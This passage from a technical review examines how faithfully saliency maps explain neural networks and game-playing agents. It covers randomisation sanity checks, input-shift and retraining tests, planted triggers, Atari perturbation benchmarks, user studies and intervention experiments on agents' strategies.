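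These results don't contradict those of the buzzsaw edits. Filan generated images to strongly activate the output, a technique that had also failed on Hilton and colleagues' agent, and did not factor attributions from a middle layer. Filan's networks also average each channel over the whole frame before the output, an architectural difference that may make distances harder to represent. But the task was narrower than playing the game and the errors were low, so the results are a reason to doubt that every network that performs well on CoinRun contains a recognizable coin detector.

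## Testing whether a map reflects the trained network

Hilton and colleagues checked the label on a detector by editing the network and letting the agent play thousands of levels. Most published maps come without such a check, and readers judge them by whether the bright regions look sensible, which is weak evidence that a map reflects the network. For example, an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, outlines the ball, the paddle and the bricks in a frame of Breakout. Many people would accept its output as a saliency map, even though it cannot explain an agent because it doesn't use a network.

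Researchers have therefore designed faithfulness tests that do not depend on a map looking plausible. They change the weights, the input or the training data, and check whether the map responds as it should if it reflected the network's computation.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputed its maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot describe what the trained network learned. In the main version of the test, they randomised the layers cumulatively, starting at the output layer and working down, and computed a new map after each step. In another version, they randomised a single layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others.

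"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested Inception v3, a photograph classifier whose weights it randomised in 17 steps, and smaller convolutional and fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. It compared maps using two measures of visual similarity and rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels by importance.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps do not show what connects an image to its correct label.

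| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the image's outlines remain | Signs change, but the image's outlines remain |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still counts as positive |
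| Guided backpropagation × Grad-CAM | Almost no change | – |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the tests, while guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM fail. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the map's values. In one example, a bird was still recognisable in the maps after they had randomised several blocks of the network, and the rank correlation of the absolute values remained high. But the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

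The outlines remain because these methods multiply by the image. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one image by two different sets of random numbers and found that the image's structure dominated both products. Many Atari games have a black background, usually stored as zero. Gradient times input is zero there whatever the weights are, so an untrained agent's map has much the same silhouettes as a trained agent's.

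Even a plain gradient can show edges without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights applied to it at positions where the ReLU is active. In an evenly coloured area, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the derivative is the same throughout. Near an edge, some positions switch on or off and the derivative changes, even if the filter is random.

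Despite its failure, guided backpropagation helped Rosynski and colleagues find two programming errors in a Seaquest agent. One was a wrongly connected layer, which is a fault in the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a map can depend on the architecture without depending on the learned weights. Guided backpropagation may therefore help to find wiring mistakes but be unsuitable for showing what an agent has learned.

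### Whether the choice of task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images used in these tests may have determined the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should depend on it and a random network can hardly respond to anything else. Similar maps from the two networks may therefore both be correct.

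In causal terms, the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the trained and random networks' maps over several tasks t that could include the same image x:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x),

where S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues' test corresponds to using only natural tasks.

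Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the trained and random networks should depend on different parts of the image:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- They paired photographs from two groups of five classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from the first group. It reached an accuracy of about 77%.

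In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the object that determined the label, whereas maps of untrained networks marked both objects. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the trained weights in at least some tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer the gradient on the basis of randomisation alone.

This is a good answer to the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network, but it does not make the method safe to use on ordinary images. The new evidence also consists of example pictures without similarity scores. Tests on agents should use frames with several objects, some of which should not affect the output. A frame with only a ball and a paddle would be about as uninformative in this test as a digit.

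### What randomisation leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that another kind of test ranks the methods in nearly the opposite order. Using a thousand photographs and three large classifiers, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph one after another. If a map is faithful, this should quickly lower the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

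One explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, is the structural similarity index (SSIM). For each patch, it includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, a covariance of 0.8 gives 0.80 and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Lower scores count as better in this test, so a method that ignores the network and returns fresh random noise gets an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks also resemble noise, which may account for some of their success.

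The other explanation is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. Let φ be the untouched lower layers and g the randomised upper layers, so that the output is g(φ(x)). If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever g is, and the pixel should be dark in a faithful map before and after randomisation.

Strong activations in φ also tend to remain influential. Suppose a layer has two equal-sized groups of units, every activation in one group is at least five times every activation in the other, and random weights connect both groups to a unit above. Binder and colleagues prove that if the weights are normally distributed and the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution will match or exceed it in at most about 6% of cases. In a network with randomised upper layers, their maps still marked the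 outline of a fish and left the surface of a lake dark.

Residual networks preserve even more, because their skip connections carry information around the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. The small Atari networks have no skip connections, so only the other two effects apply to them.

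Binder and colleagues suggest comparing the maps only at pixels to which the lower layers respond, and excluding whatever passes through the skip connections. They concede that these changes, which would make the test fairer to methods with little noise, are hard to define in general or must be tailored to each architecture. They recommend using the original test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank methods by the size of the effect.

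Binder also co-authored the paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores poorly when methods are ranked by how much their maps change. This is a reason to look closely at the choice of tests, though the arguments about noise and unused pixels do not depend on it. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the rival test has its own weakness, since it runs the network on partly implausible images and the result varies with how the experimenter alters them.

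*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomisation test to a network that processes an image as patches. The maps changed greatly, and the paper says this suggests that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". That inference is too strong, because a map of random noise would change at least as much.

### Adding a constant that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built pairs of networks that do the same thing with differently coded images. One network classified digits whose pixels ran from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. If w is a unit's list of weights, b its constant and m the shift, the new constant is

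b′ = b − wᵀm.

Each unit in the first layer then receives wᵀ(x + m) + b′ = wᵀx + b, as before. The two networks differ only in their first-layer biases and give identical outputs for corresponding images. A map should therefore be the same for both.

Shifting the input coordinates can reverse the signs of gradient times input, as the two-input function from the earlier section on attribution shows. At (0.4, 0.4), gradient times input was (0.4, 0.2). After a shift of −1, the same point has the coordinates (−0.6, −0.6). The output and the gradient of (1, 0.5) stay the same, but gradient times input becomes (−0.6, −0.3), so both inputs now appear to lower the output.

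In the experiment on digits, the gradient and guided backpropagation each gave the same maps for both networks, while gradient times input and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation gave different maps. Integrated gradients gave the same maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, which changes with the shift, but not when the baseline was zero. SmoothGrad gave the same maps only when the method it averaged did.

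Kindermans and colleagues then used non-uniform shifts. When they added a checkered pattern to every image, the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients maps for both baselines. They also calculated a shift that made the explanation of a digit look like a hand-drawn cat. They changed each pixel by at most 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. PatternAttribution, a method that takes its reference points from how the data vary, was unaffected.

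These failures are less damaging to integrated gradients than they appear. If the experimenter adds the same pattern to the baseline as to the image, the difference between them stays the same and so does the map. The failures come from keeping a baseline of zero, or choosing the darkest value again, after the pixel coding has changed. Anyone mapping an agent should therefore specify the baseline as a picture, because zero is black if the software stores pixels from 0 to 1 but mid-grey if it stores them from −1 to 1.

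Passing the test is also weak evidence. A uniform shift leaves every edge where it was, so an edge detector passes as well.

### Slight changes to the image

An almost invisible change to the input can also alter the map while leaving the output nearly the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, as showing that attackers can manipulate explanations.

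The network with two grey pixels and the score S = 2·max(0, 2a − b) + b has already shown this for the gradient. The table adds other quantities for the same change, from a = 0.21 to a = 0.19 with b = 0.40:

| Quantity for pixels (a, b) | a = 0.21 | a = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | (4, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0.84, −0.40) | (0, 0.40) |
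| Drop in score when the pixel is erased | (0.04, −0.40) | (0, −0.36) |

The score falls by only 0.04, but pixel a's share under integrated gradients falls from 0.84 to 0, so averaging the gradient over a path does not always stabilise the map. The effect of erasing a pixel changes by only 0.04, because it is the difference between two outputs, neither of which changes much.

An unstable map can still be faithful, because the slope of the score can itself change abruptly between two similar images. The instability is a problem when someone uses one frame's map as a guide to similar frames, or treats flicker in a video of maps as a change in what the agent has detected. Stability alone does not make a map faithful, since a blank map never changes.

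### Deleting and inserting pixels

A more direct test is to alter the pixels the map marks. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or scrambled image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The score for each test is usually the area under the curve of outputs, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

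In these tests, as with perturbation maps, the network may react to the unfamiliar image rather than to the loss of important pixels. Removing unimportant pixels can then also lower the output, so a poor map may look better than it is.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addresses this problem with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter removes the same fraction of top-ranked pixels from every image and trains a new network on the altered images. Images with missing pixels are therefore within the new network's training distribution. If its accuracy still drops, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones did not. The researchers train five networks for each method and each fraction, which takes a lot of computation.

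The test behaved as intended on artificial data. When the informative features were removed last, accuracy did not fall until removal reached them at 75%. However, if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. A map that correctly marks one of two redundant objects can therefore score poorly.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better, as did several methods that search for informative regions. The researchers suspected that smoothness gave Grad-CAM a small advantage over their own method. When they smoothed their maps, the difference largely disappeared.

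The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test. One possible reason is that the shape of the removed region carries information. If a detailed map traces the figure 7 and the experimenter removes exactly those pixels, the hole is shaped like a 7, and a new network can learn to recognise it. Removing the pixels marked by a blurry map leaves a shapeless hole, so accuracy falls further even though the detailed map was more precise.

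Another problem with retraining, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, is that ROAR measures a series of new networks instead of the one the map was supposed to explain. Its results indicate whether a method finds the important features of the dataset, but the original network may have relied on a feature that the retrained networks can do without.

The change is even greater for an agent, because its actions affect which frames it receives. An agent retrained on masked frames could learn a different strategy and visit different parts of the game. Repeating a training run as long as that of Hilton and colleagues' agent would also take a lot of compute. For a trained agent, rendering ordinary frames with or without an object is a more sensible way to avoid unrealistic holes.

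### Planting a known cause

An experimenter who trains a network to depend on a particular feature knows in advance what a correct map should mark. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks with added shapes work this way. An experimenter can also use training to plant a trojan, a rule such as giving a certain answer whenever a small patch, called the trigger, appears in the picture.

Casper and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), compared 16 attribution methods on images with triggers, using an edge detector and a blank map as baselines. The attribution methods often failed to identify the trigger, even though the experimenters had supplied images that contained it.

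A blank map can be hard to beat. Suppose a trigger covers 4% of an image, and the score is the average difference per pixel from a perfect map. A blank map is wrong only on the trigger, so its error is 0.04. A map that marks the whole trigger and a tenth of the remaining image has an error of 0.096, even though it would be far more useful to a person looking for the trigger. A comparison with a blank map therefore depends heavily on how the test counts false marks.

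The edge detector is a more informative comparison because a patch pasted into a photograph usually has sharp borders, so a method can mark it without using the network's weights. If a method does no better than the edge detector, the test does not show that its marks depend on the planted rule. Beating the edge detector is still fairly easy, because a planted trigger is usually small, separate from everything else and decisive on its own. Features that an agent learns in ordinary training, such as the wall beside the coin in CoinRun, may have none of these properties.

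### Perturbation maps on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues brought two of these tests to game-playing agents. They trained Deep Q-Networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and took 1,000 frames from each game. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly. The benchmark compares five methods that alter the frame and measure the change in the output:

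- covering square patches with a single colour, as Zeiler and Fergus did;
- the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues;
- SARFA, which scores the effect on the choice of action;
- RISE, which covers the frame with random masks;
- LIME, which divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, deletes different combinations and fits a simple model to the results.

Researchers often adjust the settings of such methods until the maps look reasonable. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept those with the best insertion scores among the ones that produced a map within three seconds. This tuning gave the methods an advantage on the insertion test, so their failures are stronger evidence than their successes.

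In the randomisation test, most maps changed about as much as those of the best gradient-based methods had in earlier studies. LIME's maps stayed similar by one measure, probably because LIME divides a given frame into the same patches for every network and that measure responds to the patches' edges. More seriously, the blur method's maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which most directly affects the agent's decision.

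Huber and colleagues traced this to the formula for the score. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of summing the squared changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' objection that the original score mixes the chosen action with all the others.

A short calculation suggests why. Let Δh be the change in the last hidden layer when a region is blurred, and let W be the output weights. The original score is ½‖WΔh‖². If W is random, this is on average proportional to ‖Δh‖², so a region that strongly disturbs the hidden layer is likely to score highly under many different sets of output weights. The change in a single action's output also depends on the direction of Δh, so new weights can reorder the regions when they are scored by that change.

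In the insertion test, the researchers started with a fully altered frame and restored 84 pixels at a time, or about 1.2% of the frame. They measured the Q-value of the agent's original action, which largely reflects how good the situation is, and the action's advantage, which reflects the choice. They also used two kinds of altered frame, one black and one filled with random noise. Higher numbers are better in the results for Ms. Pac-Man:

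| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (best-known way of dividing the frame, SLIC) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Huber and colleagues tried LIME with three ways of dividing the frame, including SLIC. With black frames, every method in the table beat a random map. Covering patches worked best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, which fits SARFA's design because it is designed to ignore whatever affects all actions alike. None of the SARFA maps they examined marked the game score, which the other methods regularly highlighted.

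In tests that used noise, a random map beat four of the five methods on the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man and every method on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. This was largely because the methods and the test altered the frames in different ways. When the researchers covered patches with grey instead of black, the Q-value score with noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98 in Ms. Pac-Man, but the scores with black frames fell to about the level of a random map. SARFA showed the same pattern when they switched it from black patches to blur.

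A map may therefore get a high insertion score only because it and the test altered the frame in similar ways. According to Huber and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) had already found that the results of such tests on image classifiers depend on the type of alteration. The benchmark's results also varied greatly from frame to frame, especially in Breakout, where LIME did best on most measures. The benchmark gives good reasons to prefer SARFA for studying the choice of action and covering patches for studying the value of the situation, but only for the kind of alteration the user cares about.

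### An Atari console with a known mechanism

All these tests are indirect because nobody fully knows how a trained network reaches its output. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose using the Atari 2600 console itself, a system that is complex but completely known. They follow a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor of the same family. Those methods found meaningful-looking structure but did not recover how the processor was organised.

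Maier and colleagues rewrote the console as two programs through which gradients can pass. To read a byte of memory, for example, the program multiplies each entry in memory by the matching entry in a list that has a 1 at the chosen address and 0 everywhere else, then adds the results. If the memory holds (7, 3, 9) and the program reads the last entry, the list is (0, 0, 1) and the result is 9. The derivative with respect to the memory is also (0, 0, 1), which correctly attributes the result to the last entry.

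A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to jump to another instruction, has no useful derivative. Here the program computes a smooth approximation as well and combines the two values:

output = soft + stop(hard − soft),

where "stop" tells backpropagation to treat the bracket as a constant. The soft values cancel in the forward pass, so the console behaves exactly like the original. In the backward pass, only the derivative of the soft value remains. The resulting gradient is a surrogate, because the real machine's derivative is zero or undefined at these points.

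For all 64 supported games, both programs matched an established emulator in every byte of working memory and every pixel of every frame during a fixed sequence of actions. This is strong evidence that the forward computation is correct, at least for the situations the sequence reached.

Maier and colleagues then computed gradients for a scene from Space Invaders, in which the joystick moves a cannon. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number that selects a column of the screen. A map based on this gradient would wrongly show the joystick as having no effect. When they replaced this step with one that blends neighbouring positions, the gradient for "right" was nonzero only at the cannon's edges. In the reverse direction, the gradient for moving the cannon right was +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left"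 and 0 for "up" and "down".

The researchers knew where the gradient broke down and repaired it there. The example therefore shows that the console can reveal a false map, but not that an existing method would find the correct map without this help. Maier and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. It validates the console and examines gradients qualitatively, but it does not rank attribution methods or examine a trained agent.

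The differentiable console could still help in studying agents. The draft *Saliency as causality* relied on a neural simulator of CoinRun, and the simulator's errors could appear in the draft's maps. If an Atari agent were connected to the console, the game's forward computation would be exact, although the gradients through it would still be surrogates. The agent's network would be no easier to interpret, so a map of its decisions would still need the kind of tests that Adebayo, Huber and their colleagues used.

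## What a map shows about an agent's strategy

A map covers only one frame, even if it passes every faithfulness test, yet people infer whole strategies from maps. If maps highlight the ball before each return, a viewer will probably conclude that the agent tracks the ball. Experimenters can check such conclusions by giving an agent a known strategy, changing the game or editing the network.

### From bright regions to stories about play

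Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching ordinary play, they believed that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But while the agent was positioning its paddle for the shot, their blur maps marked little besides that paddle, not even the ball. After the shot, the maps marked only the ball. They concluded instead that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that works because the ball and this particular opponent move predictably.

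This may be right, but the map has another possible explanation. The agent had a memory, and the blur alters only the current frame. If the memory already contained the ball's course, the agent could depend heavily on the ball even though the ball stayed dark in the map. Testing the agent against an opponent that moves differently would help decide between the two explanations, because memorised actions should fail more often than a shot that adjusts to the ball.

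The same method was more useful for finding faults. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents had maps that highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts, and these agents failed to avoid ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues then examined the game's rewards and found that the agent received a reward of zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. The maps gave them a reason to check the rewards, which is easy to do, but did not establish why the agents ignored ghosts.

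### Agents with a planted hint

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether maps can expose a bad strategy by building agents that had one. They added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame to show a strong expert agent's most probable action. In a game with four actions, one of four pixels was bright and the other three were dark. One group of agents learned to copy the expert from these frames. A control group learned the same task from frames with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play.

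The maps differed clearly between the two groups of agents in all three games, because the agents with useful hints depended on the hint pixels. This is better evidence than many tests with planted cues provide, because the control group's frames also contained hint pixels. A method that only traced edges would have marked those pixels in both groups, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned. The test was still an easy one, as tests with planted cues usually are.

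Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students clips of one agent from each group playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Clips | Can't tell | Agent with useful hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| With maps | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

With maps, the number of students who chose the control agent, the correct answer, rose from 11 to 18. Of the 31 students, 21 also identified the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information, whereas 21 had named the ball without maps.

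Every student saw the plain clips first, so some may have changed their answers because of the second viewing or because they guessed what the maps were meant to show. The task was also much simpler than most uses of a map, since the students only had to notice a bright patch where nothing in the game should matter, not work out how an agent uses a ball or a wall.

### Whether maps help people predict an agent

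Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested people's understanding more directly. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of four quadrants to attack. The agent estimates six Q-values for each action, one for each kind of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or a friendly one, and chooses the action with the highest sum. The researchers could therefore compare saliency maps with "reward bars", which show the six Q-values for each action.

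Their saliency maps came from changing whole objects. For example, the program removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy or altered an object's health by 30%, then measured the effect on each of the six estimates.

The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None studied computer science or had taken a course on AI, but 97 had played at least ten hours of strategy games. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to four conditions: saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their condition included. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

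People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did significantly better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.086).

The descriptions also suggest that the bars were more informative. The agent expected penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight people who noticed this flaw had seen the bars. There is only weak evidence that saliency maps helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen maps, but about half of all participants had, so a split at least this favourable to the maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

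None of the groups got better at predicting the agent over the session. At two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three others, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

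The instructions may have contributed to the modest results for saliency maps. The researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", but the maps measured how much an estimate changed when an object's properties changed. A person who imagines a gaze will probably ask what the agent noticed rather than what would have changed its choice, which is the more useful question.

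In another part of their study, Iyer and colleagues asked people to predict the actions of a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Object saliency maps and plain screenshots were equally helpful, though performance varied greatly between trials. People who know the rules can often guess a sensible move from the screenshot alone. Guessing this way works less well when the agent does something odd, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

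### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers interpret saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps to support claims about game-playing agents, with 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour or what it had learned. Only three claims had additional experimental evidence.

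Some of the explanations would be hard to test. One paper described a Seaquest agent that noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. The shooting is observable, but it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not misunderstood the diver. Another paper described an agent in the racing game Enduro that "celebrates in advance" when its map shifts from the cars to the countdown.

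Researchers tested only three of these claims against the agent's behaviour. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and repeated its usual actions. In Space Invaders, they turned the triangular formation of enemies upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues inferred from generated images that a Seaquest agent did not understand the importance of surfacing for air. When they let it play, it died mostly from suffocation.

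All three results supported the original claims. The survey shows that readers had no way of knowing which of the other 43 claims were right, but it does not show that explanations from maps are usually wrong. The 11 papers are also a selected group, because Atrey and colleagues looked for papers that used maps to explain behaviour.

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

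{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}.

For the Breakout tunnel, the template becomes: {bricks} are salient ⟹ agent has learned to {identify a partially complete tunnel} resulting in {manoeuvring the paddle to hit the ball toward that region}. The template separates the salience of the bricks, which the map can show, from what the agent has learned (R) and the resulting behaviour (B), which it cannot. An experimenter can then choose a change to the game that should leave R and B intact if the claim is true.

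The choice of change matters. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A distortion alters pixels but not the game state. Blurring the ball is an example, and most saliency methods rely on distortions.
- A semantics-preserving intervention alters the game state but keeps the concept in question. Mirroring the wall of bricks moves the tunnel but leaves it a tunnel.
- A "fat-hand" intervention also alters concepts that the experimenter meant to leave alone. Teleporting the player to test the effect of one enemy changes its distance from every other enemy too.

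### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter edit the game state before the program draws the frame. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. For each altered state, they computed gradient maps, blur maps and object maps, and averaged the saliency over a box around the object of interest.

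In Breakout, the tunnel in the original frame was bright on the saliency map. It dimmed when the experimenters shifted the bricks to the left and brightened when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right in these frames, they also moved the ball and paddle to the left along with the bricks, but the original pattern did not return. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's location, not just its presence. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed bright wherever it was.

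This is good evidence that the agent lacks a general concept of tunnels, but weaker evidence that it doesn't aim, because the experiment measured saliency on the tunnel and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that usually digs on one side may have learned to aim only there. To test the behaviour in the template, one would let the agent keep playing from each altered wall and count how often the ball goes through the gap.

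In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues thought that the agent might use the score as a guide to its route, since the game is deterministic and the same score could go with the same place in a familiar sequence. They changed the displayed score in four ways, and recorded the agent's reward and the saliency of the display over the first 1,000 time steps, averaged over 50 samples. For each change, they correlated the difference in reward from normal play with the difference in saliency. These are the results for object maps:

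| Displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Random number from 1 to 200, changed every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

All four changes altered the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the display stayed close to normal. The paper's main text describes the correlations as statistically insignificant for all but one change, but three of the p-values above, which come from its appendix, are very small. This disagreement makes little difference to the conclusion, because even the largest correlation accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation (0.274²). The p-values are also hard to interpret because successive moments in a game resemble one another. Atrey and colleagues set the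 saliency to zero after the agent's death, which may have produced some of the correlation.

They correctly conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour. But altering the score did harm the agent's play, so the map had marked something the agent used, even though the score display seems irrelevant to moving around a maze. The map could not show how the agent used the score.

An agent's behaviour can change while its gradient map stays the same. Suppose the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right" is 2d − 1, where d is the brightness of one pixel in the score display. The gradient with respect to d is always 2, so this pixel looks equally important in every frame. But the agent tends to go left at d = 0.9, where the difference is 0.8, and right at d = 0.1, where it is −0.8. Scrambling the digits would therefore disrupt the agent's route without changing the gradient map.

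The agent's worse play does not fully establish the claim about the route either. A countdown from 3,000 shows numbers the agent may never have seen in training, and unfamiliar digits could disrupt the network in ways unrelated to a route.

Enemies near the player seemed brighter on the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify close enemies and avoid them. In the last experiment, Atrey and colleagues measured the correlation between distance and saliency in 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved bright enemies closer or farther away. With object maps, the correlations for the five enemies lay between −0.063 and 0.039, and moving the enemies made almost no difference to their saliency.

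The paper presents the original impression as a spurious correlation that a simple check of normal play can expose. In its appendix's results for blur maps, however, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when closer in normal play, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the effect disappeared for four of the five and was weak for the other, at −0.126. A person watching blur maps would therefore have correctly noticed that close enemies tended to be brighter, but would have been wrong to conclude that closeness was the main reason, and watching more episodes would have strengthened that mistaken impression. Perhaps enemies come close in parts of the board where they matter for another reason.

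Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps for exploration rather than explanation. Their experiments support this caution for claims about what an agent has learned and why it acts. The narrower claim that an agent depends on a region held in the one case where they altered the region and measured the agent's performance. The evidence comes from two games and one type of agent, so it does not show how often either kind of claim would fail elsewhere.

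### Totalling saliency by object

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to this criticism in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by quantifying saliency maps rather than interpreting single frames. They total the saliency on each object, track the totals through training, and compare them with what agents do when the game changes. They call an object's total the agent's "attention" to it, although the networks contain no attention mechanism.

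They use layer-wise relevance propagation in two stages. The first stage divides the network's output among the 512 units of the last hidden layer and keeps the units that account for 90% of it. The second divides each of these units' activity among the pixels. The total for an object o is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x),

where N is the number of images, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k to the output for image x, and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the relevance of the object's pixels to that unit. Suppose two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the bricks supply 0.5 of the first and 0.2 of the second. The bricks' total for that image is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36.

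Beylier and colleagues average over the same 50 images at every stage of training, so any change in the totals must come from the weights. An edge detector would give the same totals before and after training, so a change would show that the maps do more than trace edges.

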